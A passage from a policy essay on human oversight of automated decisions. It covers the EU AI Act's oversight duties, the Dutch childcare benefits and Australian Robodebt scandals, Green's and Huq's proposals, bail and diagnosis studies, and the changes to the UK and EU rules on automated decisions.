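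The EDPS also recommends practical measures. Training should include real examples of the system's failures. In work that is not urgent, staff can record their own judgement before they see the system's output. Two people can check an important decision, either one after the other or independently. Independent checks prevent the first opinion from influencing the second, but they take more work than having a colleague glance over a finished decision.

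### Overseeing a CV-screening tool

Suppose an employer receives 4,000 applications for 20 jobs and screens them with software. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how such tools typically work. The software extracts information from each CV and converts it into numbers that it can compare with the job description. It scores how well the two match and ranks the applicants to produce a shortlist, which in this example has 100 names. A recruiter then makes the final choice.

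The recruiter reviews the 100 people on the shortlist, but nobody has considered the other 3,900 applicants. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, their low scores may count as solely automated decisions, even though a person formally does the hiring. An overseer therefore has to pay most attention to the applicants the recruiter never sees.

To have causal power, the overseer must be able to bring back a rejected applicant, lengthen the shortlist and stop the tool. A button in the software is not enough. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups to determine how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change the result. But according to the EDPS, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to change it, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny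 from above.

Epistemic access is harder to provide. Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements for recruitment software into 488 questions for providers, including what tools overseers get for interpreting a score. The vendor of a screening tool may not know the answer, because it may have built the tool on another company's language model. The Act entitles the vendor only to fairly general documentation of that model, and the model's maker can protect trade secrets.

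The provider can partly get round this by deleting one item from a CV, such as a career break, and scoring the CV again. If the score jumps, the career break was lowering it, however the model works internally. Written explanations are less reliable. The EDPS recommends them but warns that they can make people trust a system too much, especially when the explanations are simple.

An overseer's self-control depends partly on working hours, and someone who also has to fill six vacancies by Friday will not read many rejected CVs. Attention also fades when errors are rare. Airport security counters this by inserting fictional threats into X-ray images and telling screeners at once whether they spotted them, a method the EDPS recommends as a model. An employer could plant a few excellent CVs with an unusual layout and check whether the overseer notices that the software has rejected them.

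The remaining condition is fitting intentions. An overseer whose bonus depends on filling posts quickly will see looking through the rejected applications as a waste of time. Articles 14 and 26 require competence, training, authority and support, but neither mentions motives. Article 26 also does not protect overseers from dismissal for overriding the software, whereas the Platform Work Directive protects people who supervise the systems it covers.

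Suppose all four conditions hold and the overseer reads 200 of the rejected CVs. She finds that the software treats any CV with two columns as almost blank. She stops the tool, the provider fixes it, and the employer scores all 4,000 applications again. This one intervention helps every applicant who used two columns, whereas a recruiter checking each CV would have had to spot the mistake every time. Bias against an ethnic group would be harder to find this way, because the CVs may not show who belongs to it and the law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, even for detecting bias.

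According to the EDPS, sampling usually happens after the decisions have taken effect, and it may miss an error that affects only people outside the sample. The employer can avoid the first problem by holding all rejections until the check is complete. Baum and Laux still count this as live supervision, because the overseer can intervene before the decision takes effect. But a sample of 200 will probably still miss an error that affects three of 4,000 applicants.

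### Whether supervision protects people better than approval

Baum and Laux argue that supervising the system, if done well, can protect people better than having someone approve every case. They read the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring only that a person be present in the decision, so a company could comply by having someone click "approve" all day. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the oversight to be effective. A person whose approval keeps the process running is also part of that process, and may find it difficult to view it critically. If one employee has to both approve cases and supervise the system, they recommend that someone independent review the overall pattern of decisions.

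Baum and Laux's argument is conceptual, and they offer no measurements of their own. They also compare supervision at its best with approval at its worst. The two laws differ less in practice than in wording, since the Amsterdam court refused to count Uber's two reviewers without evidence that they had influenced the outcome. Baum and Laux concede that supervision can be harder than approval. Overseers have to stay alert to a process they take no part in, and they get less practice at the task than they would by doing it. So the conclusion holds for overseers who meet conditions like those set out by Sterz and colleagues, but overseers in many workplaces will not meet them.

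Article 14 itself is also open to objection because it requires that overseers "are enabled" to override the system, but not that they ever do so. If a provider built a perfect override button and nobody pressed it in ten years, that would not breach the article.

Requiring a certain number of overrides would not help, because a good system needs few. Baum and Laux add that an overseer who watches and does nothing may still be doing the job, as long as they would have stopped a bad decision, but from outside this looks the same as inattention. The EDPS mentions an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in which police officers accepted the recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure alone is not enough to tell whether the officers agreed with the system or had stopped thinking about it. Planted errors could help distinguish the two, but Article 14 does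 not require them.

Article 26 answers part of the objection by requiring deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. An employer that discovers the two-column problem and keeps using the system could therefore be breaking the law. However, this duty concerns the system and does not give individual applicants a right to have someone reconsider their score.

Supervision is weakest for people whose cases are unusual. A driver whose ratings fell while their child was in hospital does not form a pattern in any log, and an overseer who never speaks to drivers will not learn why the ratings fell. People in such cases need a hearing or an appeal. The AI Act does not take these away, because Article 26 leaves deployers' other duties under EU law unchanged. An employer with 4,000 applicants may therefore need both an overseer for the software and a reviewer for anyone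 who contests a rejection.

### When the duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as tools for CV screening and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The two main reasons given in the regulation are that the technical standards providers need to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

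Press reports that these duties already apply are therefore wrong. Some guidance predates the change, such as an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, about evidence that small companies would fail to collect before 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* may have added to the confusion. According to it, most of the Act's rules came into force on that day, including transparency rules but not those for high-risk systems.

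The postponement left the wording of the deployer's duties on staffing, monitoring and logs unchanged, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The EU, however, relaxed the general duty to make staff competent in AI. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, points out that the stricter requirements for people who oversee high-risk systems remain.

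An exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. If a system is on the market before the new date, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The regulation sets this deadline in its paragraph on systems already on the market, although the law firm Cooley presents it as the deadline for all systems intended for public authorities. An authority that buys a newly developed tool in 2028 should therefore not assume that the tool has until 2030 to comply.

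Private employers have no such final deadline. The exemption covers every copy of a model whose first copy was on the market before December 2027, so a company could buy a copy of an older CV-screening tool in 2029 and owe none of these duties. Providers update AI software constantly, so the exemption's reach will depend heavily on which updates count as a significant change.

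## The view that control belongs with institutions, not individual reviewers

Institutions decide whether to adopt a system before any overseer or reviewer starts work. The American scholar Ben Green argues that control should lie with the people who make this decision, and that they should have to defend it in public before the system affects anyone. If a public agency has a bad system, he says, it should improve the system or do without it rather than rely on staff to check the outputs.

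### What governments ask of the human

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and documents about risk-scoring tools, and sorted them by their approach to human oversight. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the software. Seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines this precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers should understand the software, have the authority to overrule it and consider other information, conditions much like those in California's later rules.

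The 41 documents are not a random sample. Ten of the fourteen on discretion concern American tools that score criminal defendants or families reported for child neglect, which Green included because they were controversial. The counts are therefore more useful for identifying the forms of human oversight than for estimating how common each form is.

Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these documents require of them. A rule against solely automated decisions encourages organisations to have someone merely sign off on the software's output, although the Amsterdam ruling on Uber has since made that riskier in Europe. A right to human review afterwards helps only those who know about it and can wait. Green also cites experiments and court data in which officials with discretion tended to override the software in the wrong cases. Part of the problem is that agencies often adopt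 a model because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

His second objection is that requiring human oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The court worried about errors and bias, but allowed judges to consult the tool in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, because a score is useless if it never changes a sentence and has the influence that worried the court if it does. His argument is a little too simple, since a judge can treat a score as one consideration among several, like a probation report.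 But Green is right that the court never settled whether COMPAS was good enough for judges to use.

Human review also lets agencies promote an algorithm as objective and still blame staff when something goes wrong. Austria's employment service praised the precision and objectivity of an algorithm that sorts job seekers, then answered its critics by describing the result as a "second opinion" for staff to review. Green adds that even perfect reviewers would lend legitimacy to systems that are unjust no matter how accurate they are, such as police facial recognition. This last point will persuade only people who already think that facial recognition is unjust.

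### Evidence first, then approval

Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it in writing, with evidence, and have the public or an elected body approve the justification.

The agency would first have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision. Green would ban some uses outright. For the rest, he considers how much the decision depends on individual discretion, and how far open and rigorous testing on the specific task has shown the algorithm to be trustworthy. The tests should be stricter when the stakes are higher.

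| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm is untrustworthy** | Mainly people, with software only where research shows that it helps | People alone |
| **Algorithm is trustworthy** | Mainly or only software | Mainly people, with software only where research shows that it helps |

An agency that wants people and software to work together must also show that the combination works, because an accurate model and competent staff can still do badly together. Green suggests laboratory trials with lay volunteers, then with the officials who would use the tool. No policy in his survey required such trials before a system went into use. Once the tool is in use, the agency should keep monitoring it, for example by checking whether overrides differ by race.

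For the approval stage, Green cites a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It requires city departments that want to use surveillance technology to submit a public report to the city council, which discusses it in an open meeting and votes. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a draft, invites comments and responds to them. This is a weaker check because the agency still makes the final decision.

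Green's proposal puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the software, but not on officials who decide without it, even if they decide badly. Green replies that an agency can reject a tool and still look for other reforms.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Around 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit. The tax administration's benefits office pays it in advance and checks entitlement later, so families can face large repayments. From 2011, politicians pressed the office to focus on fraud, and the pressure grew after a criminal group claimed benefits in the names of people it had brought from Bulgaria.

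From April 2013 to November 2019, the office ran a model every month to choose claims for checking. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 investigation by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes how it worked. The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect claims. The model compared each new claim with these examples on several dozen indicators and gave it a risk score between 0 and 1. The indicators included the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre, and whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials received the 100 claims with the highest scores but could not see which indicators had produced a score.

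The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), a junior finance minister, told parliament in a letter that officials always decided on entitlement. The office withheld payment until an official had dealt with the case. About 79,000 people went through such a check between 2014 and 2019, including applicants for rent benefit, for which the office used the same model. This figure is not a count of victims, because officials approved some of these claims and paid the arrears, while fraud investigators pursued other parents by different routes.

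Suppose a conscientious official received the file of a single mother with a low income and a foreign passport. Until the end of 2019, the office applied the law so strictly that officials could stop and reclaim her benefit over a missing document or a small unpaid part of her own contribution. Some parents had to repay thousands of euros. Under those rules, a more thorough official might have found more missing documents and done more harm. Even if the official approved the claim, the approval would have come after a delay, which foreign applicants were more likely to face. No reviewer could correct that, because the model had already selected the files and the officials did not know why.

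The case therefore supports Green's doubts about reviewers. If the office had never used the model, it would have avoided the model's unequal selection of families. But much of the damage would still have occurred, because the office would have applied the same harsh repayment rules to whichever families it checked instead.

The data protection authority found that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. The office had removed the indicator in October 2018, but only because retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors. The government resigned over the wider scandal in early 2021, and the authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million later that year, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). In a letter in April 2022, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën concluded that the office should not have used the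 model in that form. The letter also corrected what parliament had been told four months earlier, because the office had also passed the risk scores to fraud investigation teams.

### Robodebt

The Australian government took officials out of the process of checking benefit recipients' income. Its Department of Human Services had long compared the income that recipients declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, a compliance officer would look at the file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 such files a year. According to commissioner Catherine Holmes's account, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the department moved the process online after trials in 2015, and from September 2016 it sent out 20,000 letters a *week*.

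Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the employer's figure often covered a whole year. Unless the recipient explained the difference, the system spread the income evenly over the period, dividing annual earnings by 26. Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and correctly declares no income for the 13 fortnights on benefits. Their annual earnings of A$13,000 average A$500 a fortnight, so the system treats A$500 as undeclared income in each fortnight on benefits. It calculates a debt equal to the benefit they would have lost by earning it, which they are told to repay. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and many people on benefits have irregular earnings.

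Recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters so that people would respond online. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

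In November 2019 the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt. The government then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a figure of more than 500,000 victims, which may include people who never paid the debts. On 23 June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Reuters' *Australia agrees to record $309m payout to victims of illegal debt recovery* (2025) puts the total cost of repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion.

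IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who summed up Holmes's message as "There should have been a human in the loop." Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, also blame the removal of human judgement, and cite the finding that nobody meaningfully intervened in calculating the debts or notifying people during the online phase. This view has some merit, because under the old system an officer who contacted the employer would have learned when the job ended.

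However, in 2015 the department had also run a manual version of Robodebt, in which staff handled the cases but still used the tax data to raise a debt if the recipient did not reply. The method was just as wrong with a person involved. The earlier practice of looking for evidence of actual income, which officers gathered, had protected recipients. Having officers do this for 20,000 cases a week would have meant giving up the scheme, because the predicted savings depended on doing without them. Working out a past entitlement takes little discretion, and the algorithm was untrustworthy, so under Green's table, people would mainly make the decision, with software helping where it is useful, which is roughly the system Australia had before Robodebt.

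Robodebt is also a harder case for Green because institutions approved it. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct and found too little admissible evidence to refer either official for prosecution. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system produced accurate debts from the available information, and ministers then cited this as proof that Robodebt was legal.

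Similarly, the Dutch tax administration told the data protection authority in July 2017 that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The head of the benefits office withdrew that statement in April 2019.

Green's procedure would have been harder to evade because it requires a public justification, whereas Cabinet papers are not public. If the department had described averaging openly, anyone who had worked irregular hours could have seen the flaw. But an agency willing to mislead its own ministers may also mislead the public, so outsiders need to be able to inspect the system too. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving independent experts access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and considering a body with the power to audit them. It also wanted the benefits agency to consult frontline staff while designing new programmes.

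### Humanwashing

The Dutch officials did decide every case, but an applicant learns almost nothing from that about how much protection they provided. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word, modelled on "greenwashing", for language that makes an AI system look safe by mentioning a human but leaving out awkward facts about what that person can do.

Wilson and colleagues blame the phrase "human in the loop" in particular. An engineer who operates a robot remotely is in a real loop, because the robot's sensors send information to the engineer, who sends instructions back. Loan and benefit decisions usually have no such return path. In everyday English, people who are "kept in the loop" merely receive information, so a company can use the phrase for someone who controls nothing. Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask what effect the human has on decisions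 and whether there is evidence for it. If the human has no evident effect, they consider the claim likely to be humanwashing.

It is a useful question to ask a vendor, but the answer can be misleading because an overseer of a good system may have little to correct. Wilson and colleagues make a conceptual argument and do not measure how common humanwashing is. They also overstate the gap in the law when they write that the GDPR's right of access applies only to solely automated decisions. People can request their personal data whether or not a human was involved in the decision, although the specific right to information about the logic behind it is narrower.

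### Impact assessments in Canada and the EU

Some governments already require institutions to examine a system before using it. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, applies to federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions or to help officials make them. The department answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, about the system's design, data and likely effects. The resulting score places the system on one of four levels, from Level I for slight, brief and reversible effects to Level IV for very serious and irreversible ones.

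A department's duties increase with the level. At Levels I and II, software may decide without a person. At Levels III and IV, staff must be able to intervene at specific points and "the final decision must be made by a human", according to the 2021 wording that Green quotes. That version also requires expert review for systems from Level II upwards. The head of the department must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve one at Level IV. Departments publish their results, so journalists, researchers and applicants can read them.

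The department scores its own project, though, and can deduct 15% from the risk score if it earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards. That would move a system with a risk score of 58% from Level III, which begins above 50%, to Level II, where a person does not have to make the final decision. The deduction makes sense if the safeguards work, but the department earns the points for having procedures, such as consultation or a documented process for testing data for bias, and not for their results. At the upper levels, the directive relies on a human decision-maker, whom Green considers an unreliable safeguard.

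Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a *fundamental rights impact assessment* from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use high-risk AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A private employer with a CV-screening tool does not have to carry one out. Before first using the system, the deployer must describe:

- how, for how long and how often it will use the system;
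- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what harm they might suffer;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The deployer sends the result to the national market surveillance authority on a standard form, but does not need the authority's permission to go ahead. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, public authorities also enter a summary in an EU database, most of which is open to the public. A bank has no such duty, so a refused borrower may never see the assessment. The EU has postponed Article 27, along with other rules on high-risk systems, to December 2027, so its practical effect is not yet known.

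There is little evidence that assessments in general change systems. A published Canadian questionnaire records a department's answers, but does not by itself show that the department altered the software. The Dutch benefits office's risk model, for example, had a data protection impact assessment that listed the age of an applicant's citizen service number as an indicator. Its stated purpose was to determine how long the person had been in the Netherlands, which made it a proxy for nationality. Parliament received the assessment in November 2021, more than a year after the data protection authority had condemned the use of nationality itself. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën did not point out the connection and inform the authority until April 2022. The assessment had documented the problem, but an assessment has no effect until a reader recognises the problem and has the power to act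 on it.

In Australia, independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that would require federal agencies to assess the risks of significant automated decisions. It would also generally stop them from automating discretionary judgements, according to the machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Green had found that existing policies did not account for how much discretion a decision needs.

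### Who hears the individual case

Institutional control has the same weakness as supervision. A council or ministry that approves a system for everyone never hears from people in unusual circumstances, such as someone who cannot get payslips because their employer has gone bankrupt.

Individual hearings can also reveal faults that institutions miss, so agencies should read the appeals they lose to check whether their software works. People with Robodebts could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several of its members set debts aside because averaging could not prove what someone had earned. Ministers were still defending the scheme at the time. The department corrected those cases and did not appeal, but it otherwise ignored the decisions, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme therefore recommended publishing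 first-instance social security decisions that involve significant points of law or policy.

Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that Australia's reforms since the inquiry protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such failures. Carney is a former member of the tribunal whose criticism of averaging helped prompt the government to seek outside legal advice in 2018. Soon afterwards, Brookes (2026) reported on 20 October, in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, that some of Australia's most severe automated welfare penalties would resume the following week, more than two years after the government had begun suspending them because of IT errors and failures to implement policy. The employment department said it was making the necessary IT changes and improving guidance and training. Advocates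 objected that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unfair and unlawful decisions. Green's procedure would have required the government to publish that evidence and win approval before restarting the penalties.

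## The view that the machine should decide where it decides better

Green's table leaves some decisions mainly or wholly to software, if they need little discretion and open tests have shown the algorithm to be trustworthy. Other scholars would let machines decide much more. They point out that human decision-makers treat similar cases differently, hold prejudices they do not admit to, and seldom leave enough evidence for anyone to check their decisions. If software makes fewer mistakes, requiring a person to decide also harms people, such as a defendant who is needlessly jailed before trial or a patient whose doctor misses a disease.

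The Finnish loan case supports this view, even though the formula discriminated. The tribunal could establish that the man lost points for his gender and language because the formula counted both, and someone with access to it could recalculate his score with one fact changed. A loan officer who disliked Finnish-speaking men might also have refused him and cited his finances, and nobody could have tested the officer's decision that way.

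*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) gives an example of distrust of software leading to worse decisions. Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018, the city abandoned the tool under pressure from the community and returned to human decisions, which found defective pipes far less often. Psychologists call the tendency to reject a machine's output, even when it is better than one's own judgement, *algorithm aversion*. Cases in which software judges people are harder, because people, unlike pipes, have a claim to a hearing.

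### Bail decisions in New York

The best-known evidence comes from bail decisions. Soon after an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home until trial or waits in jail. At the time of the study, state law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used the records of about 758,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model to predict failure to appear from the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race.

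Comparing such a model with the judges is hard because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. The researchers knew what the released defendants did but could only estimate what the jailed ones would have done, and that estimate may be unfair to the judges. Suppose a judge jailed a man because he said in court that he would not return, and the file does not mention this. The model will treat him like other defendants with the same record, who made no such statement.

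Kleinberg and colleagues got round the problem by comparing judges who receive similar cases but differ in leniency. Suppose that lenient judges release 85 of every 100 defendants and stricter judges release 75. Of the 85 released by the lenient judges, the ten that the model rates as riskiest are then counted as jailed. That leaves 75, as many as the stricter judges released, and the researchers know how each of them behaved because all 75 were in fact released. If fewer of them missed court than of the stricter judges' 75, the model chose better than the stricter judges did, which is what the study found.

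With this method the model can jail people whom lenient judges released, but it cannot release anyone they jailed. The study's most quoted figures therefore depend on the further assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar files. If so, using the model could have reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. The researchers also found that a policy based on the model could achieve gains while reducing racial disparities.

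The judges were too lenient in some cases as well as too cautious in others. They released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model ranked as riskiest, and more than half of those released then missed court. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the judges, and it did better than they did. It followed their usual habits but not their departures from them, which suggests that many of those departures reflected inconsistency rather than insight.

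These results come from simulations on old data, and no judge in the study used the model. The study also measured success mainly by court attendance. By that standard, releasing a risky defendant so that the defendant could keep her job was a mistake, although other people might call it mercy. The researchers also checked other outcomes, including violent crime, and the model did better than the judges on those too.

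### Diagnosing simulated patients

Medicine provides newer evidence about much more capable AI. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* that compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both had to reach a diagnosis by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who could use reference materials, 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

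An earlier study of the same system, Nori and colleagues' *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), compared it with physicians who could not look anything up and who got only about 20% right. The newer comparison is fairer to the doctors. The emergency cases also help answer the complaint that medical journals publish puzzling cases that most doctors will never see.

A clinic still differs from the simulation. Doctors examine their patients, and a generalist would refer many of the hardest cases to a specialist. A diagnosis is also only part of a decision about a patient, who may prefer a few good months to a longer life in treatment. But with gaps of 47 and 33 percentage points, a hospital would need a very good reason to have a person make the diagnosis.

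### Huq's right to a well-calibrated decision

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asks what could justify a right to a human decision when the state hands out benefits or uses coercion. He considers only decisions that software could plausibly make, those that institutions make in large numbers and with enough past data for prediction. Welfare claims, hiring and bail qualify, but many civil and criminal trials do not. Since people also design the software, he thinks such a right is about *when* a person takes part in the decision.

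He examines four possible justifications and concludes that none supports a general right:

- **Accuracy.** People might make fewer mistakes across the population. The bail study is evidence against this, at least where the task is to predict something.
- **Participation.** People have an interest in taking part and giving their reasons. But an agency can collect their evidence before the software runs, or hear them afterwards.
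- **Individual treatment.** Software might judge people as members of a group, or fail to reason about them. But a judge who has a few minutes for each defendant also relies on what similar people usually do.
- **Effects on society.** Automation might give more power to those who already have it. Adding an official to each decision would not obviously prevent that.

A defender of the view would give the replies in this list. The second is the weakest, because someone in jail can lose a job while waiting for a hearing.

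Huq proposes instead a *right to a well-calibrated machine decision*, which people could enforce in court. In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*) = *s*, where *S* is the predicted risk and *Y* = 1 means that the defendant fails to appear. For example, about 20% of defendants with a predicted risk of 20% should fail to appear. Calibration alone is a weak requirement, because a court could meet it by giving every defendant the average risk, which would be useless for deciding whom to release. Huq's right is broader than the statistical term and includes due process, privacy and equality.

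Huq would also keep machines away from some decisions. If no good measure of job performance exists, an employer should stop using software to evaluate its staff. Nor should software make decisions that require moral judgement. This second exception could be large. For example, whether to take a child into care depends partly on a prediction of harm and partly on what counts as adequate parenting, and Huq's rule would allow software to help only with the prediction.

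The right concerns the quality of the tool, so it does not guarantee anyone a correct result. In the essay *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, published in the magazine Psyche, Huq warns that individual appeals can add errors. He imagines wealthy parents who appeal against low grades their children deserved. Suppose software grades 1,000 pupils and gets 100 wrong. Sixty families appeal, ten of them rightly, and the examiners raise the grades of those ten pupils and of 20 whose grades were already correct. There are now 110 wrong grades, and the new errors favour families who know how to appeal. Huq therefore wants review to focus on the tool's overall performance as well as on individual cases.

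Yet some people need the individual review that Huq worries about. He himself retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who failed an automated background check and did not get federal housing assistance. The check had flagged her wrongly, and the error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. A tool that makes this mistake with one applicant in 10,000 may be very well calibrated, but Taylor needed someone to correct a fact about her, which higher average accuracy would not have done.

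The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* restates Huq's proposal as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. Under this version, an agency with a poor model and careful staff would have to leave the decision to the staff.

### Better at what, and for whom

A model's accuracy is always measured against an outcome that a person chose to predict. "Failure to appear" covers both a defendant who fled the state and one whose bus was late. Rearrest depends partly on where the police patrol, so a model could predict it perfectly and still give higher scores to people who live on more heavily policed streets. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be counted, and that this changes the nature of the decision.

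Defenders of the machine can reply that judges also pursue goals, often without saying which. People can criticize a machine's written target, and a legislature can change it. This argument is convincing for bail, because New York's law already specified which risk mattered. It is less convincing for hiring, because an employer can easily record how long people stay but not how much they help their colleagues.

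A model can also make fewer errors overall but more errors for a minority. Suppose officials decide 1,000 cases, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, and get 20% wrong in each group, or 200 in total. A model gets 10% wrong in group A and 40% in group B. Total errors fall to 130, so anyone who looks only at the total will recommend the model, even though the error rate in group B has doubled.

The obvious reply is to measure results for each group separately and refuse to use a model that harms one of them. An agency can do this more easily for a model than for 50 officials who each handle a few cases from group B. The agency could also let the model decide only for groups where it is more accurate, but using different procedures for different groups creates its own legal problems. Measures of fairness can also conflict, so someone has to choose between them, even under Huq's right, which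 includes equality.

The remaining objection is that people may be owed reasons as well as accuracy. Solove and Matsumi believe that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not yet ready to weigh, and may never be. A defendant who goes to jail because her predicted risk is 40% can fairly ask why she should be jailed for what other defendants did. The model's accuracy does not answer her question, because the model provides no grounds for jailing her beyond that number.

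A judge who jails her on instinct owes her the same answer, though, and may give a reason that had little to do with the decision. AI can now write fluent reasons too, but they may not explain the result either. So the demand for reasons counts against any decision-maker who cannot give honest ones. An explanation and a prompt appeal may be enough for a loan, but for jail they come too late. Someone could therefore accept Microsoft's results and still want a judge to hear the defendant first. If the bail study is right, judges will then jail some people whom the model would have released.

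### Articles 22A to 22D in the United Kingdom

British law has moved towards letting machines decide, for reasons that do not depend on whether they decide better. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, which have applied since 5 February 2026.

Article 22A keeps the conditions of a significant effect and no meaningful human involvement. It also requires anyone assessing whether the involvement was meaningful to consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling.

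Article 22B keeps a restriction for decisions that use sensitive data. Software may make these decisions on its own only with explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The article also forbids solely automated decisions based on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground for using data for purposes such as preventing crime.

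Other significant decisions may be solely automated if the organisation has an ordinary legal ground for using the data and provides the safeguards in Article 22C. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Article 22D allows ministers to make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement or a significant effect, and to add to the safeguards.

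A British lender that uses no sensitive data can let software refuse a loan without the applicant's consent and without showing that automation is necessary for a contract. The applicant can still reach a person, but only after the refusal.

None of the four articles requires the software to decide better than the people it replaces. A lender may automate its refusals because software is cheaper, even if its staff made fewer mistakes, as long as it meets its other duties under data protection and equality law. Huq's right would be harder to satisfy, because an applicant could challenge the quality of the model.

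### The proposed change to the EU's rule

The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Current law gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. Under the Commission's version, a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only in those three situations. The proposal would also allow a decision to count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise".

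EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects to both changes. According to EDRi's *Beyond Simplification*, the first would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. This wording could matter in doubtful cases, even though "forbidden unless" and "allowed only if" logically cover the same decisions. Courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and in SCHUFA the CJEU treated Article 22 as a prohibition.

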